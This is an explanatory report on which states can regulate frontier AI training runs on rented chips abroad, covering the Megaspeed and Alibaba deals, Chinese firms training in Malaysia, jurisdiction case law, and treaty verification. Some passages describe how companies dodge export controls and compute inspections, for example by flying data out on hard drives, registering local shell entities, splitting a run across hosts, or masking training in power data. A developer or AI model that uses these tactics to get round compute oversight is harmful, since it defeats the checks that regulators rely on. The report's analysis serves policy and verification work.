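# Jurisdiction over companies and citizens who train frontier AI on rented computers abroad

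## How a training run ends up abroad, and which states can regulate it

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, takes weeks or months of continuous computation on thousands of specialised chips. This computation is called a training run. The company developing the model often rents the chips from a cloud provider, a firm whose customers use its computers over a network. A company with its headquarters in one state can rent machines in a second state from a provider in a third, and the machines will probably contain chips that an American company designed.

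States mostly regulate through territory and nationality, so when a company trains a model on rented computers abroad, both the home state, whose nationality the company holds, and the host state, where the computers are, have a basis for regulating it. Researchers have proposed treaties that would cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations, such as a multiplication). Under any such treaty, someone would have to apply the cap to runs abroad. Some people would give that job to the host state, and others to the home state. Others would rely on the United States, which controls the supply of the best chips, or on cloud providers, which deal with the customers directly. Sceptics think home states will not restrain their own leading firms, even after signing a treaty.

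### Who takes part

An offshore training run involves many companies. The best documented chain involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that rented computing capacity to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Reuters reviewed 110 entries from Megaspeed's internal records for 2024 and 2025, with a total face value of about US$13.3 billion, and The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes the largest of them.

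| Role | What it does | In the Megaspeed records |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designs the model and directs the computation | Not established |
| Ultimate parent | Sits at the top of the customer's chain of ownership | Alibaba, China |
| Local subsidiary | Signs the rental contract | Apex Enterprise Solutions, Singapore |
| Cloud provider | Acquires servers and rents out their use | Megaspeed, Singapore, and its Malaysian subsidiary Speedmatrix |
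| Server supplier | Builds chips into servers and sells them | Aivres Systems, California |
| Chip supplier | Designs the chips | Nvidia, United States |
| Data-centre owner | Supplies the building, power and cooling | YTL DC South, Malaysia, among others |
| Host state | Governs the territory where the machines stand | Malaysia for the largest sites |

In deals this large, a provider may know its main customer before it owns the servers. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Singapore corporate records obtained by Bloomberg, reports that Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and on 18 June paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance. Megaspeed pledged shares in Speedmatrix as security. An unnamed person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit, the usual practice among "neoclouds", young cloud companies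 that wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy Nvidia chips. Customs data show that Megaspeed began importing those chips within a week of the payment.

One contract seems to run through most of the chain. Apex's agreements include a supplement, listed at US$1.1 billion, for 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second), due by the end of February 2026. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded a US$804 million order with Aivres for 249 computing modules built on Nvidia's GB300 chips. Nvidia rates a 72-chip GB300 rack at about 180 petaflops in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, and 249 times 180 is exactly 44,820. This match suggests that the two deals are linked, but Reuters did not report a link. It also could not establish which transactions went through, who used all the equipment, or whether anyone obtained the American export licences that some of the sales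 may have needed.

On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist, citing a risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026) reports Alibaba's reply that Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and notes that nobody has found that Megaspeed broke the rules. Citing one unnamed person, it also gives a larger figure for the prepayments, around US$4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies.

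### What reporters have found

Nearly all the known cases involve Chinese companies, because the United States has tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China since 2022 but for years left Chinese companies free to rent the same chips elsewhere. Most of the evidence comes from news reports that rely on unnamed sources, though corporate registers, customs data and leaked records support parts of it.

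*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes one training run in detail. In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with fifteen hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet. Their employer, which Huang and Lin do not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre. Engineers in China had already spent more than eight weeks preparing the data and adjusting the training program, since they could not easily make large changes once the data had left. The four engineers returned with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the numbers that govern its output.

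The Chinese company had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a Singaporean subsidiary. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors audited end users more strictly, the data centre asked it to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which both sides thought might attract less scrutiny. The company registered one in Kuala Lumpur with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as parent. A corporate registry document supports the account of the registration; the rest comes from people involved in the trips.

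Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), an Agence France-Presse story, reports that the Malaysian trade ministry was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. The ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres there could make their own commercial decisions, but that circumventing export controls was illegal. China's foreign ministry said Beijing requires Chinese firms to follow local laws, and neither government pointed to a rule about the training itself.

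The largest Chinese developers appear to do the same on a larger scale. TechSpot, relaying a Financial Times report that cited unnamed people with direct knowledge of the work, reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent, were running parts of the training of their Qwen and Doubao models in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. The companies typically sign long leases or usage agreements with operators that keep legal control of the hardware. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was an exception because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the bans and could train at home.

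ByteDance's plans had grown by March 2026. According to Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, it was working with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian provider, to install about 500 Nvidia systems with some 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani then operated about $100 million worth. According to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*, Nvidia had no objection and considered the deal consistent with American export controls. ByteDance wanted the machines for research outside China and to meet customer demand, so some may never train a frontier model.

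The case that drew a response from Washington is also one of the least clear. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model whose benchmark results came close to those of the newest American systems. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported the accusation, to which Moonshot did not respond. Unlike most of these stories, this one cites a named official, but he described the use for training only as likely. Hess's *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (2026) later described a search for rented chips in Europe. Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia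 B300 servers in China* (2026), also published later, covered documents about a deal for 32 servers with banned chips inside China, which Moonshot disputes. Kimi K3 may have been trained abroad, in China or both.

Kratsios's post was still enough to start a review. A few days later, the enforcement arm of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that polices chip exports, began drawing up two lists of countries. Bloomberg reported the work on 7 August 2026. One list covered countries where black markets physically move chips into China, and the other covered countries whose chips Chinese firms use remotely. The second list was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was not then illegal, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

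Chinese companies expected the gap to close. By 12 November a major Chinese cloud provider had discussed locking in Nvidia capacity overseas, other companies had contacted data-centre operators about reserving it, and smaller developers were considering approaching large providers in South-East Asia. The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) attributes this to three unnamed people. Four days later the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for large data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

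### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers distinguish two kinds of jurisdiction. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules that apply to given conduct. Enforcement jurisdiction is its authority to compel compliance by search, seizure or arrest. A state may exercise enforcement jurisdiction in another state's territory only with that state's consent.

The usual starting point for both is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer of the watch, and a Turkish court convicted him. France objected that only the state whose flag the ship flew could try him. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, found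 for Turkey in 1927, on its president's casting vote after the judges split six to six.

The judges reasoned that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Within its own territory, though, a state may apply its laws to people and events abroad unless a rule forbids it. Turkey could therefore apply its law to a collision outside its waters, and it could arrest the officer because he had come into a Turkish port. If he had stayed in France, Turkish law could still have applied to him, but Turkey could not have arrested him there.

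A state still needs another state's consent to enforce its laws there. In June 2025 American officials and the Singaporean authorities together inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore and interviewed its chief executive. Without Singapore's consent, the American officials would have had no right to conduct an official search there, however strong their case under American law.

The permissive half of *Lotus* is less widely accepted today than the other half. A 1958 treaty reversed the outcome for collisions at sea, and lawyers now generally expect a state that regulates conduct abroad to show some link to it. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) cites the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, an influential summary of the law, under which a state needs a "genuine connection" to what it regulates. Four kinds of connection matter for a training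 run.

Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate people, property and conduct on its territory. The host state has the clearest claim, since the chips, the building and the electricity are all there. The home state may also have a territorial claim over work done within its borders, such as the eight weeks the engineers spent preparing data in China, or the work of anyone who controls a training run abroad from home.

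The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. It covers the parent company and any engineers who are citizens of the home state. It covers a foreign subsidiary less easily, because a company usually has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated.

Under the effects principle, a state may also regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect on its territory. The United States relies on this principle when its antitrust law restricts how firms in Africa, Asia and Latin America set their prices, since price-fixing abroad can raise prices for American buyers. The principle is harder to apply to a training run, because a model that has only been trained has usually not affected anyone in the regulating state yet. The state would have to base its claim on harm it expects, and other states could fairly question how likely that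 harm is.

The protective principle covers conduct by foreigners abroad that is directed against a state's security or other fundamental interests. Counterfeiting its currency is the textbook case. A hostile government training a model for attacks on a particular country might qualify. A company that trains an oversized model to sell chatbots would be a poor fit, even if the model is dangerous, because the company's conduct isn't directed against any state.

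Criddle lists two further grounds, harm to a state's nationals abroad and universal jurisdiction over crimes such as genocide and piracy. Neither gives much support to a rule against training itself, because training alone injures no one and is not a universal crime.

These grounds overlap, and they don't rank one state's claim above another's. Two or three states can lawfully regulate the same run and give its developer contradictory orders. Criddle thinks the conventional list allows too much. He argues that a state violates another people's right to self-determination when it imposes laws on them that they have not accepted. But he makes exceptions for a state's own nationals abroad, provided they keep their full political rights at home, and for norms that the other people has accepted, for instance in a multilateral treaty. Under the second exception, a state could apply a treaty's training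 limit by statute to foreigners in a host state that had joined the treaty, but not in one that had stayed out. Most international lawyers are more permissive than Criddle, so a rule that meets his conditions should be fairly safe.

### Reach through the market

A state can also influence conduct abroad by setting conditions for entry to its market. The main example in this field is the European Union's AI Act, which applies to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever they are established. It also covers providers and deployers based in other countries when people use their AI systems' output in the Union. Criddle cites this provision among current examples of extraterritorial law.

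A provider that offers a general-purpose model in the Union must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, even if it trained the model on another continent. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) gives the example of an American developer that loses the right to sell its services in the EU because it trained on a pirated website operated in Ukraine. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, as the paper acknowledges elsewhere, so the paper goes too far in adding that foreign companies must follow every requirement of the Code to enter the market. The binding duties are those in the Act.

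None of these duties apply to a model that its developer never offers in the Union and whose output nobody uses there. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could train a very large model in Malaysia, use it only inside its own laboratories or sell it only in China, and have no duties to the EU. Controlling market access also comes too late to limit training, because by the time the Union can demand documents about a finished model or keep it out, the computation is over.

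### A common example

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10^26 FLOP (no such treaty exists). The home state has joined the treaty, and a parent company there owns a subsidiary incorporated in the host state. The subsidiary rents 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the host state from a cloud provider based in a third country. It uses them for a run of 2×10^26 FLOP, twice the limit.

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs get less, because chips wait for data and for one another. Meta reported between 38 and 43 per cent of the maximum when it trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s, so 40 per cent is a fair assumption:

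50,000 × 989×10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 1.98×10^19 operations a second

2×10^26 ÷ 1.98×10^19 ≈ 1.01×10^7 seconds ≈ 117 days

The run crosses the treaty limit on day 59, halfway through. A state that wants to prevent the breach, instead of only punishing it afterward, has about eight weeks from the start of the run to act.

A cluster of that size is well within what companies already order. Megaspeed's records list 3,450 servers with H100 chips and 3,066 with H200s, which compute at the same speed but have more memory. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 52,000 chips, if all of them arrived and none of the entries overlap. The example's 6,250 servers would draw some 64 megawatts before cooling, and the lease with YTL alone covers 96 megawatts. ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, would finish the same run in roughly 64 days. The 300 servers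 in the hard-drive story would have needed more than three years to reach even 10^26 if they held H100s.

The example is small compared with frontier training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch had earlier found that the computation used in the largest runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. If growth has continued at roughly that pace, the largest runs of late 2026 exceed 10^27 FLOP, but this is an extrapolation, and developers publish few figures. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the example's 50,000 chips 585 days, so a frontier developer would rent more chips or newer ones.

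Several states have power over different parts of the example run. The host state has authority over the site and the subsidiary, and its officers can enter the data centre and switch off the power. The home state can order the parent to stop, fine it and prosecute its directors, but it cannot send anyone there without the host state's consent. The provider's state can order the provider to close the customer's account, which staff at its headquarters may be able to do remotely. The United States, where Nvidia designs the chips, can block the next shipment, but the run will still finish on the 50,000 chips already installed unless the provider drops the customer to protect its future orders.

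## The view that the host state should answer for the computers on its soil

The most direct way to apply a training limit is to make the state where the computers are located responsible for applying it. Only that state has enforcement jurisdiction there, so it can cut the power, seize the machines and admit foreign inspectors. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), argue that states with AI computers on their territory are better placed to impose rules on AI than states without them.

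Sites are also easier to keep track of than companies. A customer can register a new local company, as the one in Huang and Lin's account did, but a site for 50,000 chips needs land, cooling and a large grid connection. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000. They expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. A register of large AI sites would probably be shorter. Malaysia, one of the busiest hosts, has 117 data-centre projects, according to posttoday's *มาเลเซียสั่งดาต้าเซ็นเตอร์ทำตามกฎชิป AI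 สหรัฐ หวั่นกระทบการลงทุน* (2026), and many of them may hold few AI chips.

Making one state responsible for each site should also spare companies contradictory orders, but only if other states agree not to issue their own. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses public information to examine 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. The 18 per cent operated by American companies made up 48 per cent of the total investment. A host regulator will therefore often give orders to a company that also answers to the US government. The paper identifies no operator for about half the projects. A host could close that gap by refusing to license a site until it knows who runs it.

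### How a host would apply a training limit

The host would first decide which sites need a licence. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its maximum performs about 1.25×10^22 FLOP a year, so a site needs about 8,000 H100s to reach the common example's limit of 10^26 FLOP within a year. At the example's rate of power use, those chips would draw about 10 megawatts before cooling. If the host licensed only sites above that size, a developer could spread one run over several smaller sites.

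Scher and colleagues would set a much lower threshold. Under their draft, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. The threshold has to be low because their training limit is only 10^24 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about two years. Each state would give an international technical body a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips.

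A register of chips is only a start. Sastry and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that knowing where chips are and who owns them reveals only a limited amount about their use. The example run crosses the limit on day 59, so it could begin and exceed the limit between two quarterly updates without changing any entry in the register.

The host would therefore also require operators to declare which customer is running which job, on how many chips and for how long. Most of this information already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud providers' billing records and metadata as usable now, since providers log chip-hours, chip types and network use for their own purposes. But the figures come from the companies under supervision, and Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom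 had no independent technical way to check the amount of computation a developer reports.

Inspectors could rule out a forbidden run in a given year by confirming how the site used most of its chip-hours, a method researchers call compute accounting. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of maximum speed, and the example's 50,000 chips supply 438 million hours a year. If inspectors can account for 84 per cent of those hours, too few remain for such a run. A cautious inspector would allow for a more efficient run. At the chips' theoretical maximum speed, 28 million hours would be enough, so inspectors would have to account for about 94 per cent.

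If the total for a run approaches the limit, the host orders the subsidiary and the cloud provider to stop it. If they refuse, officials can cut the power. Scher and colleagues would require any state that discovers a run over the limit to report and halt it. The host's order should also cover the site's storage, because developers save copies of a model throughout training to recover from faults, and anyone who takes the latest copy out of the country can resume the run elsewhere.

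### What inspectors could establish

Inspectors can count chips with methods available today. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe visits in which inspectors would check a random sample of serial numbers against the register, then leave cameras to show whether anyone adds or removes hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect that states willing to grant access could set up such a system within a year or two.

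Finding out what the chips are computing is much harder. An inspector could read the customer's code, but it may be among the company's most valuable secrets, and perhaps the state's. The inspector could instead rerun part of a declared job on other machines and compare the results. Both sides would have to trust those machines not to leak the code or the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They prefer to divide the chips into groups of about 128 and restrict the connections between groups. The chips could still answer users' text queries, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. This would suit a site that had agreed not to do any large-scale training, but it would be of little use at a site allowed to train with up to 10^26 FLOP, because permitted runs need the same fast connections as forbidden ones.

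Power meters avoid the problem of secrecy. Chips in a large training run alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. Scher and Thiergart suspected that operators could easily disguise this pattern. But in simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a meter on the site's power supply detected nearly all undisguised training. The only disguise that worked well would require about twice as much computation, or more. They have not tested the method on a real data centre. A regulator also couldn't determine from the meter whether two months of training produced one large model or five smaller ones, so it would still need the operator's declarations.

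A closer check compares the current a chip draws with earlier recordings of permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that this worked well on one real chip, provided the recordings contained only permitted work. If the operator secretly ran training while inspectors made the recordings, the monitor could later miss training without any sign of a fault.

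*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses from finding undeclared ones. Site inspectors are better placed to check declared uses, while states would rely more on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to find hidden sites. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the tools closest to ready for use, though they can't say how well these would work. They expect that operators could get around most of the technical methods until researchers have developed them much further.

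A developer can also split a training run between host countries. Suppose the example's subsidiary trains for 58 days in one country, moves the saved model to a second country and trains it there for another 58. Each host would see a run just under 10^26 FLOP, but the finished model would have used nearly twice that. To catch this, hosts would need more than a register of sites. They would have to share records of each model's history, so that the second host knew the model arriving on its territory was already half-trained.

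Some states may refuse inspections. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, fearing for their trade secrets. He suggests inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen racks, to check for tampering with remote monitoring equipment. That would protect secrets, but the whole system would depend on the monitoring equipment.

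### What hosts require now

Malaysia has mostly regulated the movement of chips and data centres' use of resources. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to export or tranship advanced American AI chips, and the state of Johor, which has many of the large data centres, has turned down projects over their use of water and power. These rules do little to regulate what a foreign tenant does with chips that stay in the country.

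On 12 November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centres' operations, including their use of high-performance chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Such a law could provide the legal basis for a limit on training, though its aim for now is to answer suspicions that companies use Malaysia to get around American export controls. Six days later, after Washington announced new restrictions, the minister said that operators should comply with them (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). By 24 November officials were preparing an advisory for operators about companies on the American blacklist (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

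Singapore has tightly controlled data-centre construction, but none of the rules described here measures or limits training. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019, partly because of their energy use, and in 2023 selected four proposals totalling about 80 megawatts, little more than the example's cluster would need. One winner was a consortium that included ByteDance, so Singapore was selecting for efficiency and economic value rather than screening out Chinese tenants. A 2024 amendment to its Cybersecurity Act also lets the government set security and incident-reporting duties for major cloud and data-centre providers. When Singapore prosecuted people over Nvidia servers in 2025, it charged them with fraud for allegedly lying to the suppliers about who would use the servers.

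In the United Arab Emirates, the published conditions for the largest sites come mainly from contracts and American export licences. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) describes the agreement that accompanied Microsoft's 2024 investment of $1.5 billion in G42, the country's leading AI company. G42 promised to follow American export controls and, according to Microsoft, to check its customers' identities to exclude Chinese entities. A joint committee reviews compliance every quarter, and disputes go to arbitration in London. In September 2024, the US government approved advanced chips for a facility in the Emirates that Microsoft operates, with restrictions on who may use them and how.

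Stargate UAE, a larger campus that G42 is building for OpenAI and others, had no comparable agreement when Chavez wrote in October 2025. He expected licences for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia to forbid Chinese technology and personnel, require activity logs and audits, and give the United States the right to inspect. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements.

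The Gulf deals suggest that a host state will accept outside supervision of its data centres when it badly wants the chips. But the United States designed the deals' conditions to keep technology from China, and they would not stop OpenAI, an American developer, from training a model of any size. Quarterly meetings would also be too slow to stop such a run, because the first phase of Stargate UAE should hold about 100,000 GB300s, which at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in under twelve days.

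Few other potential hosts have binding rules for model developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models.

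### Lenient hosts and lenient flags

If host states apply the limit, developers may train in whichever is most lenient. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which is critical of this argument, quotes OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight. OpenAI has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but developers aren't the only ones who worry about this. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues (2024) think that oversight could make cloud providers in the countries that impose it less competitive.

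Shipping has had this problem for a century. A ship has the nationality of the state that registers it, and on the high seas that state normally has exclusive jurisdiction over it. Some states run open registries, which accept foreign-owned ships for a fee. These registries usually offer low taxes and let owners hire crews from anywhere. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage. The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, but the requirement has had little practical effect.

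The weakness of this system became clear in 1978, when the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to coordinate inspections of foreign ships in their ports. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until its owner repairs it, and the authorities can ban a repeat offender from the region. They also rank flags by how often they detain ships flying them, and they inspect ships with poorly ranked flags more often. Delays are expensive, which gives owners a reason to choose a well-ranked flag and registries a reason to police their own ships.

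Standards did improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have been on the Europeans' white list of better-performing flags for years. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre described a "race to the middle", in which open registries raised their standards without matching the strictest maritime states. But inspectors only see ships that come to their ports. Since 2022 many tankers carrying sanctioned oil have moved to small registries that can do little to supervise them, and these tankers mostly avoid the stricter ports.

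Data centres differ from ships in ways that help the host. An owner can change a ship's flag in days, but a data centre stays where it is. A host that tightens its rules may lose future projects, but it keeps its authority over existing data centres. A lenient government also can't attract large training runs unless it has plenty of power and a supply of advanced chips. When Lehdonvirta and colleagues surveyed six large cloud providers in October 2023, they found AI chips for rent in only 30 countries.

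Companies that rent computers can move more easily than data centers can, though, and new host countries can emerge quickly. The same survey found only one location in Malaysia with AI chips, and those were V100s, a model from 2017. It left out smaller providers and private clusters, so it may have missed some. Less than two years later, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary recorded its large order for GB300s. Chinese companies went to Malaysia for chips they could not buy at home, and a strict training limit in one country could similarly send developers to another.

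Training also has no equivalent of the port visit. A ship registered in Liberia has to unload somewhere, which gives stricter states a chance to inspect it, but a developer can finish a run in a lenient country and take the model home as a file while the computers stay beyond the reach of other states' inspectors. Shipping standards rose because of port inspections, so a limit on training that only host states enforced would probably do worse than the shipping system unless nearly every country with enough chips and power joined.

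### Who bears the burden

Hosts can fairly object that this arrangement makes them bear the costs of a limit other states negotiated. Data centres have brought Malaysia nearly US$100 billion in investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 at RM123.5 billion and reports that the new American restrictions may endanger projects that depend on Chinese demand for AI. A training limit could drive away some of the same customers. The host would also have to pay inspectors and defend its orders in court, while the developer's headquarters and most of its profits stayed in the home state.

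Hosts might also have little say in the rules. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the executive council would at first consist of the United States and China, either of which could veto the technical body's decisions. Malaysia would admit inspectors under limits that those two governments could change without its agreement. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the two countries lead AI development and that a small council can act quickly. They would offer other countries benefits for joining, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would keep sanctions in reserve.

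Licence fees could cover the cost of inspections, as fees support ship registries, and a treaty could require the developers' home states to contribute. But the host would still have a limited view of the company. Malaysian officials can search a data centre in Johor and question the subsidiary's local directors, but they can't compel executives in China to explain what else the parent is training, or where.

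## The view that the home state should answer for its firms and citizens

The home state can question a parent company's executives, freeze its bank accounts, withdraw its licences and prosecute its staff, wherever the computers are. A company usually decides at its headquarters how large a model to train, and pays for the training from there. Supporters of the nationality view conclude that the state where those decisions happen should be responsible for applying a training limit.

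### What the home state can reach

The US Supreme Court showed how far this power extends in *Blackmer v. United States* (1932). Harry Blackmer, an American oil executive living in France, ignored two subpoenas to testify at a criminal trial in Washington. A court fined him $30,000 for each refusal and took the money from property it had seized in the United States, so nobody had to arrest him in France. The Supreme Court upheld the fines because Blackmer was still a US citizen. A frontier developer has far more to lose at home than Blackmer did, including its cash and its right to do business there.

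The home state can also demand records. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both have laws requiring their companies to give the government data no matter where the companies store it. A home regulator could use a similar power to get training logs from the parent company, even if the only copy was on a server in Johor.

Making home states responsible would solve two problems that host states have. When a developer splits a training run between two host countries, the same parent company controls both halves, and its home state can ask for the total computation used. A treaty that relied on home states would also need fewer members. Most developers of the largest models have their headquarters in the United States or China, so those two governments could cover most of them even if a host such as Malaysia stayed out.

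### Which state is a company's home

A person's citizenship is usually easy to establish. States use three tests for a company's nationality: where it is incorporated (the state under whose law its founders set it up), where it has its seat (the place from which its managers run it), and who controls it.

A company's home state can depend on which test is used. Alibaba's listed parent is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, has its headquarters in Hangzhou and has shareholders all over the world. ByteDance's parent is also incorporated in the Cayman Islands. If incorporation were the only test, the Cayman Islands, a British territory with fewer than 100,000 people, would be the home state of two of China's largest developers. The US Bureau of Industry and Security avoids this result in some of its chip controls by covering any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

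The leading judgment on corporate nationality is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970). Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated in Toronto in 1911 to supply electricity in Catalonia. It worked through three Canadian subsidiaries and others that were Spanish. In 1948 a Spanish court declared it bankrupt, and its business ended up with a Spanish competitor. Canada pursued the company's case until 1955. Belgium then sued Spain on behalf of Belgian nationals who, it said, owned most of the shares.

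The judges dismissed the claim by fifteen votes to one. They reasoned that Spain's measures had injured the company, and that only the company's own state could bring a claim for that injury. They identified this state as Canada, where the company was incorporated and had its registered office, and noted that it had kept close links with Canada for over fifty years. They feared that if every shareholder's state could bring a claim too, states would make competing claims and international business would become less secure.

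*Barcelona Traction* concerned which state may bring a claim for a company. A state's authority to regulate a company is a separate question, but lawyers commonly apply the same rule to both. A subsidiary incorporated in the host state is therefore normally the host's national, even if a foreign parent owns every share. In the common example, the company that rents the 50,000 chips is the host's national.

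In 2006 the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafts codes of international law, added an exception in Article 9 of its articles on diplomatic protection. A company can have the nationality of the state where its management and financial control are located, but only if foreigners control it and it does no substantial business where it is incorporated. In *Nationality as an essential ingredient of diplomatic protection*, Enabulele and Ewere (2013) argue that existing law does not support this exception. The exception would do little for the example's home state anyway, because a subsidiary running a 64-megawatt cluster does substantial business in the host state.

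An earlier edition of the American Restatement, from 1987, suggests a better approach. It says that a state should not ordinarily regulate a foreign company just because the state's nationals own it, but that orders addressed to the parent company are easier to justify.

### Laws that follow nationals abroad

Some laws cover the foreign subsidiary itself. The Code of Federal Regulations applies the American sanctions on Iran to a foreign company if an American holds at least half its equity or a majority of its board seats, or otherwise controls it. The civil penalty falls on the American parent, which the government can reach. Other states have resisted such rules, as a Dutch court did in the *Sensor* case of 1982, so a drafter who wants to avoid a dispute will usually put the duty itself on the parent.

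Article VII(1)(c) of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to apply its criminal law to prohibited acts "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality". A chemist who makes nerve gas abroad therefore commits a crime under the law of the chemist's own country. The clause does not cover companies. If an AI treaty copied it word for word, the home state would have to prosecute citizens who worked on the example run in the host country, but would not have to prosecute the subsidiary.

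Many states have been slow to carry out even this limited duty. The convention took effect in 1997. By July 2025, 132 of its 193 members had fully extended their criminal law to nationals abroad and nine had done so in part, according to the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) from the OPCW, which administers the convention. In 2013, 122 members had full coverage, so the number has risen by fewer than one a year. Governments supply the figures, which cover laws, not prosecutions.

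Fifty-two states have no such law, but for AI it matters more whether the few states with frontier developers have one. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) lists China among the members that do, and the American statute expressly covers offences that US nationals commit abroad. Both governments have already accepted for chemical weapons the kind of duty that the nationality view would give them for AI.

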